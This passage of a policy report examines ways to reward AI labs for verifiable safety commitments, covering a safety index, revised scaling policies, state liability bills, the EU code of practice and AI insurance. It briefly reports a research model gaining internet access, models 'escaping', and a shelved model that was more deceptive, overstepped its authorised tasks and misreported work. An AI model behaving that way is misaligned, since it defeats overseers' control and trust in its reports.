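| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | |

Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in July, but the changes among the top scorers are too small to mean much. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because of a 0.03-point difference. Between editions, the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and either change could move a score by that much. xAI's larger fall may be partly due to its not returning the survey, its first failure to do so since the first edition.

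The index has the same limitation as the White House study. The institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it, and it has to assume official company reports are truthful. The institute is also not neutral. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an institute-backed 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A lender that tied its interest rate to the overall score would be rewarding companies partly for agreeing with the institute.

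The institute's most useful finding for judging rewards, which doesn't depend on the grades, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

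### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

Anthropic's change is the best documented of the four. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the safeguards that models would need as they became more dangerous. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if it reached the next level of capability without adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public promise not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

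Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, turned some of these hard commitments into goals. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and rules for publishing risk reports. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic explicitly does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, and now treats a pause as something to consider, depending partly on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

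Anthropic (2026) presented the revision differently, as a way to keep what had worked and to add "new measures to increase the transparency and accountability of our decision-making". This is partly justified, since the new policy has a section on outside review of the risk reports, covering how Anthropic chooses reviewers, when they work and what access they get. Anthropic weakened a promise that would have been very expensive to keep and added others that are cheaper and easier to check. The additions are more practical to reward, but they are worth less to the public if a bad risk report no longer obliges the company to stop.

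The pressure here came mainly from rivals. The new policy has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", and the other three companies' changes also take competitors' behavior into account. OpenAI's revised framework, for example, allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. The estimates in the previous section may help explain these changes. If a 60-day delay costs a large lab $550 million in profit, a year-long pause at the same rate would cost about $3.3 billion, more than four times the $753 million package of hypothetical rewards. A reward of that size would not have been enough on its own to preserve the promise to pause.

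A promise that binds each lab only if its rivals also make it would cost far less than a unilateral one, and the labs have moved towards that idea. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support for a pause. All three made this conditional on other leading companies, including those in China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that none of the proposals specifies what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. Until someone writes those terms, there is no commitment for a government or investor to reward.

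By 8 July 2026, Anthropic had also revised the policy four times in less than five months, issuing versions 3.1 through 3.4. Some revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but a three-year reward for keeping a safety policy would need to fix the version at the start, or at least require someone other than the lab to approve changes.

### Costs that labs accepted without payment

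In the months after the index appeared, OpenAI twice did roughly what a strong safety pledge would have required, although it had weakened its own pledge. On 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

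An 11-day pause would idle about $600 million of computing at a hypothetical lab that spends $20 billion a year on computers for frontier training, although the lab could recover part of the loss by using the machines for other work. The most obvious pressure on OpenAI came from the summer's hacking incidents, after which another escape would have been hard to excuse. The European Commission's new power to fine AI companies, even if disputed, was another reason to look careful. Some pressure also came from staff. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Competition was a reason not to pause, but rivals could gain only a limited advantage in 11 days.

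OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), relayed the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Some of these faults would have hurt sales, because businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions or misreports its work. OpenAI also had a replacement nearly ready, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. Shelving the earlier model therefore delayed sales of an improved model by perhaps a month, and may have kept OpenAI from releasing an inferior product.

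Anthropic reportedly delayed its next training run in November 2026, the month of its share offering. This is weaker evidence than a shelved product, because outsiders can't easily tell a delay made for safety from one caused by late chips or an unfinished design. They also can't infer the motive from the timing, because a company selling shares has reasons to appear both careful and fast.

Governments put pressure on labs in two earlier cases, once as a customer and once as a regulator. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract over this self-imposed limit. Yet when an interviewer asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know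 how the system had been used. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A limit on military use is hard to count as a verifiable commitment if the lab cannot tell how its customer used the model.

The other case is Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. Anthropic withheld it from general release and in June launched Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5, citing national security. After that, any lab with a similar model had a commercial reason to be cautious, since having the government reverse a launch is costly and embarrassing.

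### What a reward would have bought

These cases make additionality, or whether a payment changes what a company does, a practical problem. If a hypothetical programme had paid $1 million for every indicator in the White House study that a company could document, by the end of 2024 it would have owed about $255 million for evidence that companies had already published without payment. OpenAI would have received $25 million and Apple $4 million, so most of the money would have gone to companies that did not need encouragement. A programme that paid only for weight security would have owed just $8 million out of a possible $48 million, leaving much more room for improvement. But companies could have claimed some of the remaining $40 million by describing defences they already had. To buy better security, the programme would have to base payment on the result of an inspection.

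Paying for restraint is even more wasteful if most labs would have shown it anyway. Suppose four labs each have a model that fails its alignment tests, and three would hold it back without payment. A government that paid $250 million to every lab that held back would spend $1 billion to change one decision. Nobody knows the real proportion. OpenAI's shelved model became news, but a company that released a model despite poor test results would have reason to keep quiet about it. The known cases therefore probably make labs look more restrained than they are.

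A reasonable reply to the additionality objection is that unpaid restraint may not last. For more than two years, Anthropic's policy contained a promise to pause, but the company then weakened it. OpenAI could relax its new rules on internet access next year without breaking any contract. A reward that a lab would lose by loosening a measure could make a substantial difference over three years, even if the lab would have adopted the measure unpaid at the start. The proper comparison is with what the lab would do without the reward in the third year, when memory of the incident that prompted the measure has faded and a rival may be ahead.

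The case for a reward is strongest for measures that labs could afford but have not adopted on their own. One example is a controlled trial of how much an AI model helps people cause serious harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies had run such a trial on the flagship model the institute assessed. Few if any had obtained a genuinely independent review of their safety tests. If a lab did either after a reward became available, the funder would have better grounds for crediting the reward than if the lab had published another framework.

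## Laws that offered legal protection in return for safety measures

Labs could afford independent review of their safety tests but have rarely adopted it. In 2025 and 2026 American legislators considered protecting labs from lawsuits in return for such reviews, or for much weaker measures. The proposals that offered the strongest protection failed. California adopted a voluntary system of outside checks with almost no legal benefit for labs that take part, while Illinois made audits compulsory. The European Union, which already regulates the labs, gives modest advantages to those that sign a code of practice.

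| Measure | What a lab would gain | What it would have to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Near-total immunity for injuries and property damage | Have a private body certify the model | Replaced by a weaker version |
| California SB 813, May 2025 | A presumption that it took reasonable care | The same | Stalled |
| California SB 813, final | The right to cite an audit as evidence | Choose to have an audit | Law, September 2026 |
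| Illinois SB 3444 | Immunity for the largest disasters | Publish two safety documents | Stalled, May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nothing | Have a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Law, July 2026 |
| Connecticut pilot | Less than a full safe harbour | Volunteer for outside verification | Law, 2026 |
| Federal RISE Act | Immunity for errors in professional use | Publish technical documents | Not passed |
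| EU Code of Practice | Simpler supervision, perhaps lower fines | Sign and follow the code | Open since 2025 |

### Where private certification came from

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI. The government would set the required results, such as a limit on some kind of accident, and the private regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving them. AI companies could choose their regulator but would have to hire one, so the scheme needed no reward for joining. The government could withdraw the licence of any regulator that did its job badly.

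Ball kept the licensed private bodies but made joining voluntary. The labs' reason to join would be the shield against liability for customers' misuse of a model. If the government withdrew a body's licence, the labs that body had certified would lose the shield, so labs would have a reason to avoid lax certifiers, at least if they expected the government to catch them. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight*, Ball helped come up with the idea behind California's SB 813, and by October 2025 was a policy fellow at Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the bill.

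### How California's offer shrank

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records, according to the bill versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A month later its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with an AI bill. Under the new text, the attorney general would approve one or more private certifiers to check whether developers took "heightened care" and followed best practice on risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models escaping control. Later versions called these certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs).

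The certificate was a complete defence for anyone sued over an injury or property damage from a certified system, unless the misconduct was intentional. This went well beyond Ball's plan, because it covered a lab's own carelessness as well as misuse by customers. It also protected companies that used the system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but puts its cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer.

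The committee also pointed out that, because the bill counted only intentional misconduct, a company that used a certified system would be safer in court if it never looked for dangers. A developer would have little reason to do more than the certificate required, as economic theory predicts.

The check was weak because the attorney general had to approve at least one certifier, could not modify an applicant's plan, and would rely on each certifier to audit its own independence. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations could qualify, and that it was one of them. Fathom might therefore have profited from issuing the certificates, which would have added to the conflict of interest that arises whenever labs choose who verifies them.

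Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue for injured people, argued that the shield was unnecessary. When a court decides whether a company was careful, it can already consider whether the company followed a good safety standard. A lab could therefore use a certifier's good standard in its defence without the shield, and victims should not lose their claims because a lab followed a poor one. These lawyers earn their living from lawsuits, but their argument is sound, and California eventually adopted wording in line with it.

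Industry groups also opposed the bill, but they objected to the certification that came with the legal protection. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were undefined, that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise, and that the bill kept industry out of the certifying bodies. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to use established standards organisations instead of creating new ones. The bill's only registered supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals, including academics who argued that independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency.

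In response to the criticism, McNerney agreed at the end of April 2025 to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The new version no longer protected companies that merely used a certified system. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

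The presumption of reasonable care was probably worth very little. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff must already prove that the developer was careless. A presumption that can be rebutted mainly defeats plaintiffs who have no contrary evidence, and they would usually lose anyway. The certificate might still impress a jury or persuade some victims to settle for less. If it cut a lab's expected damages by a tenth, the lab would save $50 million a year, on the earlier assumption of a 1% yearly chance of a $50 billion judgment. That is half the assumed $100 million cost of an audit. A presumption that only unusually strong evidence could rebut would be worth more, but it would also leave more victims without compensation.

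The Judiciary Committee approved the weaker version 10–0, but the Appropriations Committee held it on 23 May 2025, which stopped it for the year. That October, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that a refined bill would change the type of legal protection. McNerney's new text, dated 5 January 2026, dropped the presumption altogether. He had promised certified developers "certain legal protections" in his first press release, *McNerney Introduces Bill*. By the time the Senate passed the bill 31–7 in January 2026, he was calling it the Voluntary AI Standards Act.

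The protection was most likely removed because it had drawn opposition without winning over the companies it was meant to attract. Removing it did not win them over either. In the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), TechNet objects that the new bill "lacks clear incentives". TechNet had thus opposed the bill both with the protection and without it. Its members may have thought the protection was worth less than the trouble of certification, or TechNet may have used whatever argument was available against a bill it disliked.

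### The law California passed

Legislators kept narrowing the bill over the summer. A June version would have created a seven-member state commission and two sets of standards, one for meeting California law and a stricter one for labs that wanted to exceed it. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. Legislators removed the commission and the two-tier system in August. The Assembly then passed the bill 67–6, and the Senate agreed 39–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

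The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for approving IVOs. Labs do not have to hire an IVO. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the lab it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of the system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

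An Assembly committee added that last clause in July. It gives a lab almost nothing new, because the consumer attorneys had said courts could already do much the same thing. It might make a judge more willing to admit the evidence, but hiring an auditor is also a risk. If the auditor finds a serious fault and the lab doesn't fix it, a victim's lawyer may be able to obtain the report and use it to prove carelessness. The law may therefore appeal most to labs that expect an audit to find no serious faults.

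SB 813 as signed includes neither the compulsion that Hadfield and Clark proposed nor the reward that Ball proposed instead. The best argument for it is that California first needs competent auditors. Legislators had removed audit requirements from several earlier AI bills, including SB 53, one version of which would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) attributes these removals to the lack of any framework for deciding who may conduct an audit and by what standards. Business groups had described the field of AI auditing as "virtually non-existent". If the new law produces qualified auditors by 2028, legislators could later require audits or offer a better reward for them.

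### Immunity for disasters in Illinois

In Illinois, State Senator Bill Cunningham's SB 3444, introduced in February 2026, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer would have qualified if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to the official synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

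A lab would therefore have owed nothing for ordinary carelessness once the harm was large enough. Suppose a lab negligently released a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, and courts valued each serious injury at $5 million. The lab could owe $495 million if 99 people were seriously injured, but nothing if 100 were.

The Illinois bill's conditions would have added almost no safety work. California already required large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, notes that compliance with a similar framework in another state would satisfy Illinois too. An agreement to be bound by the safety rules drawn up under the EU's AI Act would also qualify. Several of the largest labs could probably have qualified with documents they already had to publish. The bill required no outside audit, and labs could redact trade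 secrets.

A lab could also qualify for immunity by signing an agreement that gave a federal agency access to its models for research and risk assessment, and allowed the government to publish information about its evaluations of released models. This comes closer to a verifiable commitment, because an outsider would examine the model itself. But a lab could choose whichever route to immunity was easiest, so the bill gave it no reason to choose this one.

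OpenAI backed the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who works on public policy for the company, testified that state laws should avoid inconsistent requirements and lead towards a common federal system. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, that would have required public safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for certain harms to children.

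Two law professors whom Munis interviewed criticised the shield. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness holds them to a very low standard. Weil, who has helped legislators write bills that would increase AI developers' liability, called OpenAI's approach "pretty indefensible". Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As Wisor described it, the poll question did not mention that companies would have to publish safety documents to qualify, but this requirement is so weak that mentioning it might not have changed many answers.

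By mid-April Cunningham had conceded that the final bill was very unlikely to include sweeping legal protection. OpenAI withdrew its support for the legal protection in May, and on 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee.

### Illinois requires audits instead

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 the same month, and the governor signed it in July. It covers developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train their models with very large amounts of computing power. Most of its duties resemble California's, but from 2028 these developers must also hire an outside auditor every year.

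The auditor will have access to all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also describe the audit's methods and the auditor's conflicts of interest. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency can read the report, and the public gets a summary.

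OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, even though it offers them no protection in return. One reason may be its low cost. A $100 million audit would cost a lab with $17 billion in quarterly revenue about 0.15% of its yearly revenue. A mandate also puts the same burden on every large rival, so a careful lab need not fear falling behind. For a measure this cheap, a law that binds every large lab may be enough without offering anything in return.

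However, the developer still writes the safety framework it is audited against, so an auditor may only confirm that the developer kept a vague promise. California's abandoned 2025 scheme would at least have made developers meet a certifier's standard. From 2028, money paid to a large developer just to hire an auditor would be mostly wasted, but it could still be useful if the lab agreed to an audit against a standard that someone else had set.

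### Smaller offers in Connecticut and Virginia

Connecticut passed a pilot programme for IVOs in 2026. Fathom, which promotes such laws, called it the first state to fully authorise a pilot. In the same announcement, Hadfield described the programme as a working version of a system in which the government sets safety goals and companies choose verification for its benefits. Those benefits are limited because a verified company does not get outright protection from lawsuits or state enforcement. A business association complained that the pilot offers no true safe harbour.

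The complaint is correct, but the programme may still be useful. A company that wants to sell AI to hospitals or banks may value verification as evidence for its customers, and smaller vendors already buy insurance for this reason. A frontier lab needs it less, because its customers already know its name and may have few alternatives. Legislators would therefore learn little about how the largest labs would respond from a pilot that attracts start-ups.

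Virginia has only ordered a study. In April 2026, its governor signed a law requiring a legislative commission to consider whether the state should set up a system of IVOs and to report by 1 November. The law passed 84–14 in one chamber and 40–0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026). The margins suggest that legislators readily support verification when they do not yet have to decide what a company receives for it.

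### The federal RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over errors their products make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them to serve clients. In return, a developer would have to publish a model card describing the model's training, testing and limits, and a specification of how the model should behave. It would have to keep both documents up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness, and the professional would remain responsible for using the product with care. Congress has not passed the bill.

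Publishing a specification lets outsiders check some of a lab's claims. If a lab states that its model should refuse to give a certain kind of medical advice, anyone with access to the model can try to get that advice from it. But publication does not show whether the lab has described its training and testing accurately, and Lummis's bill does not require an independent audit of those descriptions. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish documents about how their models should behave, so much of the new information would have to come from other developers.

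Lummis's bill also removes liability where customers can already put commercial pressure on a lab. It would do little to change the lab's liability to victims of an escaped model or an AI-assisted attack, because those victims are not a professional's clients. The bill is therefore less dangerous than SB 3444, but it also gives a lab little reason to work on preventing catastrophes.

### The EU Code of Practice

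The European Union makes it easier for AI companies to comply with an existing law if they commit to its Code of Practice. The Code, completed on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies to providers of the most capable models, who must assess severe risks, report to the EU's AI Office on each model, and in many cases use independent external evaluators. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, within five days, which goes further than California's rule.

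The European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that do not sign must explain how they comply by other means and can expect more requests for information. The Commission can also take the code's commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not create a presumption that a company has obeyed the law or protect it from private lawsuits.

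The possible reduction in fines is probably worth little. If a company had a 5% chance each year of receiving the maximum fine of €300 million, and signing cut that fine by a fifth, the reduction would be worth €3 million a year on average. Simpler dealings with regulators may save more, especially for a company that releases several models a year.

Even so, most of the leading American labs signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon accepted the whole code in the summer of 2025, as did France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called other parts harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the AI Act required.

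Such a small reward could attract so many labs because the AI Act applied to them whether or not they signed. A lab that didn't sign would still have had to prove compliance in some other way, so following the code may have added little cost. In a country with no such law, the same lab would bear the full cost of the code in return for the reward alone. Europe's experience is therefore a poor guide to what a voluntary American scheme could achieve with the same modest benefits.

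### What labs wanted and what legislatures would give

OpenAI has asked for uniform rules more consistently than for immunity. In August 2025, its chief global affairs officer asked California's governor to count compliance with federal and international frameworks as compliance with state law (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). SB 3444 included a similar rule. When the liability shield became unpopular, OpenAI dropped it and supported SB 315, which copied many of the duties that other states had already imposed. These choices suggest that a single set of rules is valuable to a large lab even without protection from lawsuits, though OpenAI may have dropped the shield simply because it had little chance of passing.

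In 2024 Anthropic expected some form of third-party testing to become a legal requirement but wanted to develop the system gradually. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that the government should require independent tests of the most powerful models and block the release of any that failed. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would let evaluators publish their criticisms and would seek public or pooled money to pay them. Anthropic might benefit if its rivals had to take on costs it already bears, but this would not make the checks weaker.

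American legislators have been willing to let a safety check count as evidence, but not to let it defeat a victim's claim. They had good reason to refuse, because none of the bills was backed by evidence that a certificate or a published document would reduce accidents enough to justify taking compensation away from victims. There have been few bills, and the same organisation wrote or promoted several of them, so it is too early to conclude that no legislature would ever accept a better design.

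Even a successful state shield would have been worth less than it appeared on paper, because people harmed elsewhere could often sue under another state's law. If court judgments against a lab were spread across the country in proportion to population, Illinois would account for almost 4% and California for about 12%. Complete protection from the hypothetical $50 billion judgment would then be worth about $20 million a year in Illinois and $60 million in California, compared with $500 million for nationwide protection. A California law might protect labs based there more widely, since courts sometimes apply the law of the place where a company acted, but only Congress could reliably provide protection worth the full $500 million a year.

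Congress may follow the Illinois approach instead. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) twice a year. The IVO would see unredacted records and judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate, which goes further than checking whether the developer followed it. Fathom promoted the same kind of institution in California, but the draft would make developers use one, as Hadfield and Clark originally proposed.

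None of this shows how a lab behaves once it has legal protection. A certified lab might spend the money it saves on more safety work, or do only the minimum needed to keep its certificate. The closest evidence comes from state laws that protect companies from some data breach lawsuits if they follow a cybersecurity standard.

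## What AI insurers sell and what they ask for

Insurers can reward safety measures without new legislation, and some already require safeguards from the AI companies they cover. Most of these companies sell or use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and their policies are far too small for a frontier lab. No insurer publicly offers a frontier lab a lower premium for a safety measure that outsiders can check.

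### How much cover the labs have

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower (*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*). Even $300 million would have paid only a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic's own insurance did not fully cover that settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

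Both companies have considered other ways to pay claims. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic was reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements. Both companies had also reportedly explored captives, which are insurance companies that firms own and use to insure themselves.

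Anthropic warned in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, before its share offering, that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also said one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. Companies tend to list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, because investors can sue over risks it left out. But Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's policy, had already said that insurers lacked enough capacity for companies that build models. Neither article gives a dollar limit for Anthropic's cover, so the disputed OpenAI figure is still the best guide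 to scale.

A discount on that much cover would save a lab little compared with the $100 million assumed earlier for an audit and related work. Even at Trout's top rate of 10%, $300 million of cover would cost $30 million a year, so a 20% discount would save $6 million a year.

The labs also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at the fees a customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a business that paid $2 million and lost $40 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $2 million. The main exception is intellectual property claims, which several large developers promise to cover for their customers. CSIS reports that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concludes that such contracts leave the businesses using AI with most of the liability. The caps do not bind people who never signed a contract, such as the victims of a cyberattack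 by an escaped model, so a lab's largest uninsured exposure is probably to these third parties.

### Why insurers hold back

To set a premium, an insurer needs to know roughly how often losses will occur and how large they will be. Known losses from AI range from 812 Canadian dollars, which a chatbot's false statements cost Air Canada, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. The number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, so even recent claims do not reliably predict next year's. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in mid-2025 and found that most answers were based on opinion rather than data. Insurers often could not tell whether a customer was using AI.

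Insurers also worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each pay $1 million, and each customer has a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, costing $100 million, and will almost never face more than 130. Now suppose all the customers use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in it harms them all. The average yearly cost is still $100 million, but in a year when the fault occurs, the insurer owes $10 billion. It would have to hold far more money in reserve, and customers would pay for that reserve through their premiums.

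The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. It judged that generative AI fails three, strains five and passes one. One of the failures is that customers know much more about their own AI systems than insurers do, which CSIS considers the most fundamental problem. Verifiable commitments would help with this, because an insurer could check a safeguard instead of relying on the customer's description. They would do less about simultaneous claims, because carefully audited businesses that all depend on one model could still suffer the same failure at the same time.

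### Policies that exclude AI

Insurers wrote most of today's business policies before generative AI became common, and many of those policies do not mention it. Such policies may still cover an AI accident, which the industry calls silent cover. Since 1 January 2026, American insurers have been able to remove some of this cover with standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The wording comes from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for much of the industry.

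Some insurers want to go further. W. R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, the insurer could refuse to pay if a customer sued a shop over a dangerous product and alleged that AI had written the safety instructions, even if an employee had written them.

More than 60 insurers sought approval for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of such requests, according to reporting that CSIS cites. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to, so these figures do not show how many businesses have lost cover. AIG, for example, obtained approval but said it had no plans to use it.

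CSIS fears that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, because many businesses treat uninsurable activities as forbidden. In 2012 the United States and its European allies kept most tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off their liability insurance, which nearly all major oil terminals require. Frontier labs, by contrast, don't need to show proof of insurance before releasing a model, so insurers cannot block a release by refusing to cover the lab.

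*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed map of the market. It compares 55 threats, such as false answers, stolen data and agents that act outside their instructions, with 26 insurance products and exclusions: 14 products that advertise AI cover, six ordinary types of business insurance and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public documents, using language models to help find sources and check consistency. They settled disagreements by discussion and chose the more cautious code where doubt remained.

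| Position on the threat | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 | Share of the 461 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers it expressly | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Neither covers nor excludes it clearly | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excludes it | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| Does not apply, or too little evidence | 969 | 67.8% | |

Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it, and they call the result an upper bound because the contract might cover less. The counts are also not weighted by money, so a small specialist policy counts as much as the whole market for standard cyber insurance. More than half of the 26 items were products designed to cover AI. The counts therefore do not show that insurers cover half of AI risk. The Geneva Association compared 14 AI risks with eight ordinary types of corporate insurance and found cover available in only 13 of the 112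 combinations and limited in another nine. Both results can be true if specialists are entering the market while ordinary policies offer little cover for AI.

The finding most relevant to frontier labs is that none of the products Leung and colleagues examined covers the combined losses many policyholders would suffer from a failure at a company whose model they all use. The wording also leaves it unclear whether an individual customer's policy would cover that customer's own claim.

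### What the specialists ask for

Trout (2026) observes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that ordinary insurers create an opening for start-ups when they exclude AI. The demand seems real. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who buy corporate insurance in six countries, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI threats, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it.

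Specialist insurers differ in what they require. Before offering cover, underwriters at Beazley ask customers structured questions about how they manage AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, including a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. In that kind of policy, the tool's seller guarantees a level of performance to its customers and the insurer backs the guarantee. If a seller promised 95% accuracy and the tool was only 90% accurate, the seller would owe its customers compensation and could claim it from the insurer. This is close to a verifiable commitment because the promise is precise and the insurer loses money if its evaluation was wrong, but it concerns a tool's accuracy rather than a catastrophe.

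The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched publicly in July 2025, ties its liability cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. The standard has requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. A company that sells an AI agent first puts the required safeguards in place and documents them. An outside auditor then reviews the evidence, while testers attack the agent, for instance by trying to make it reveal private data. If the agent passes, the company gets a certificate to show customers and can seek up to $50 million of cover. Testers repeat the attacks during the year, because an update to the agent could undo a safeguard. Leung and colleagues coded AIUC's policy as covering 44 of their 55 threats, more than any other product.

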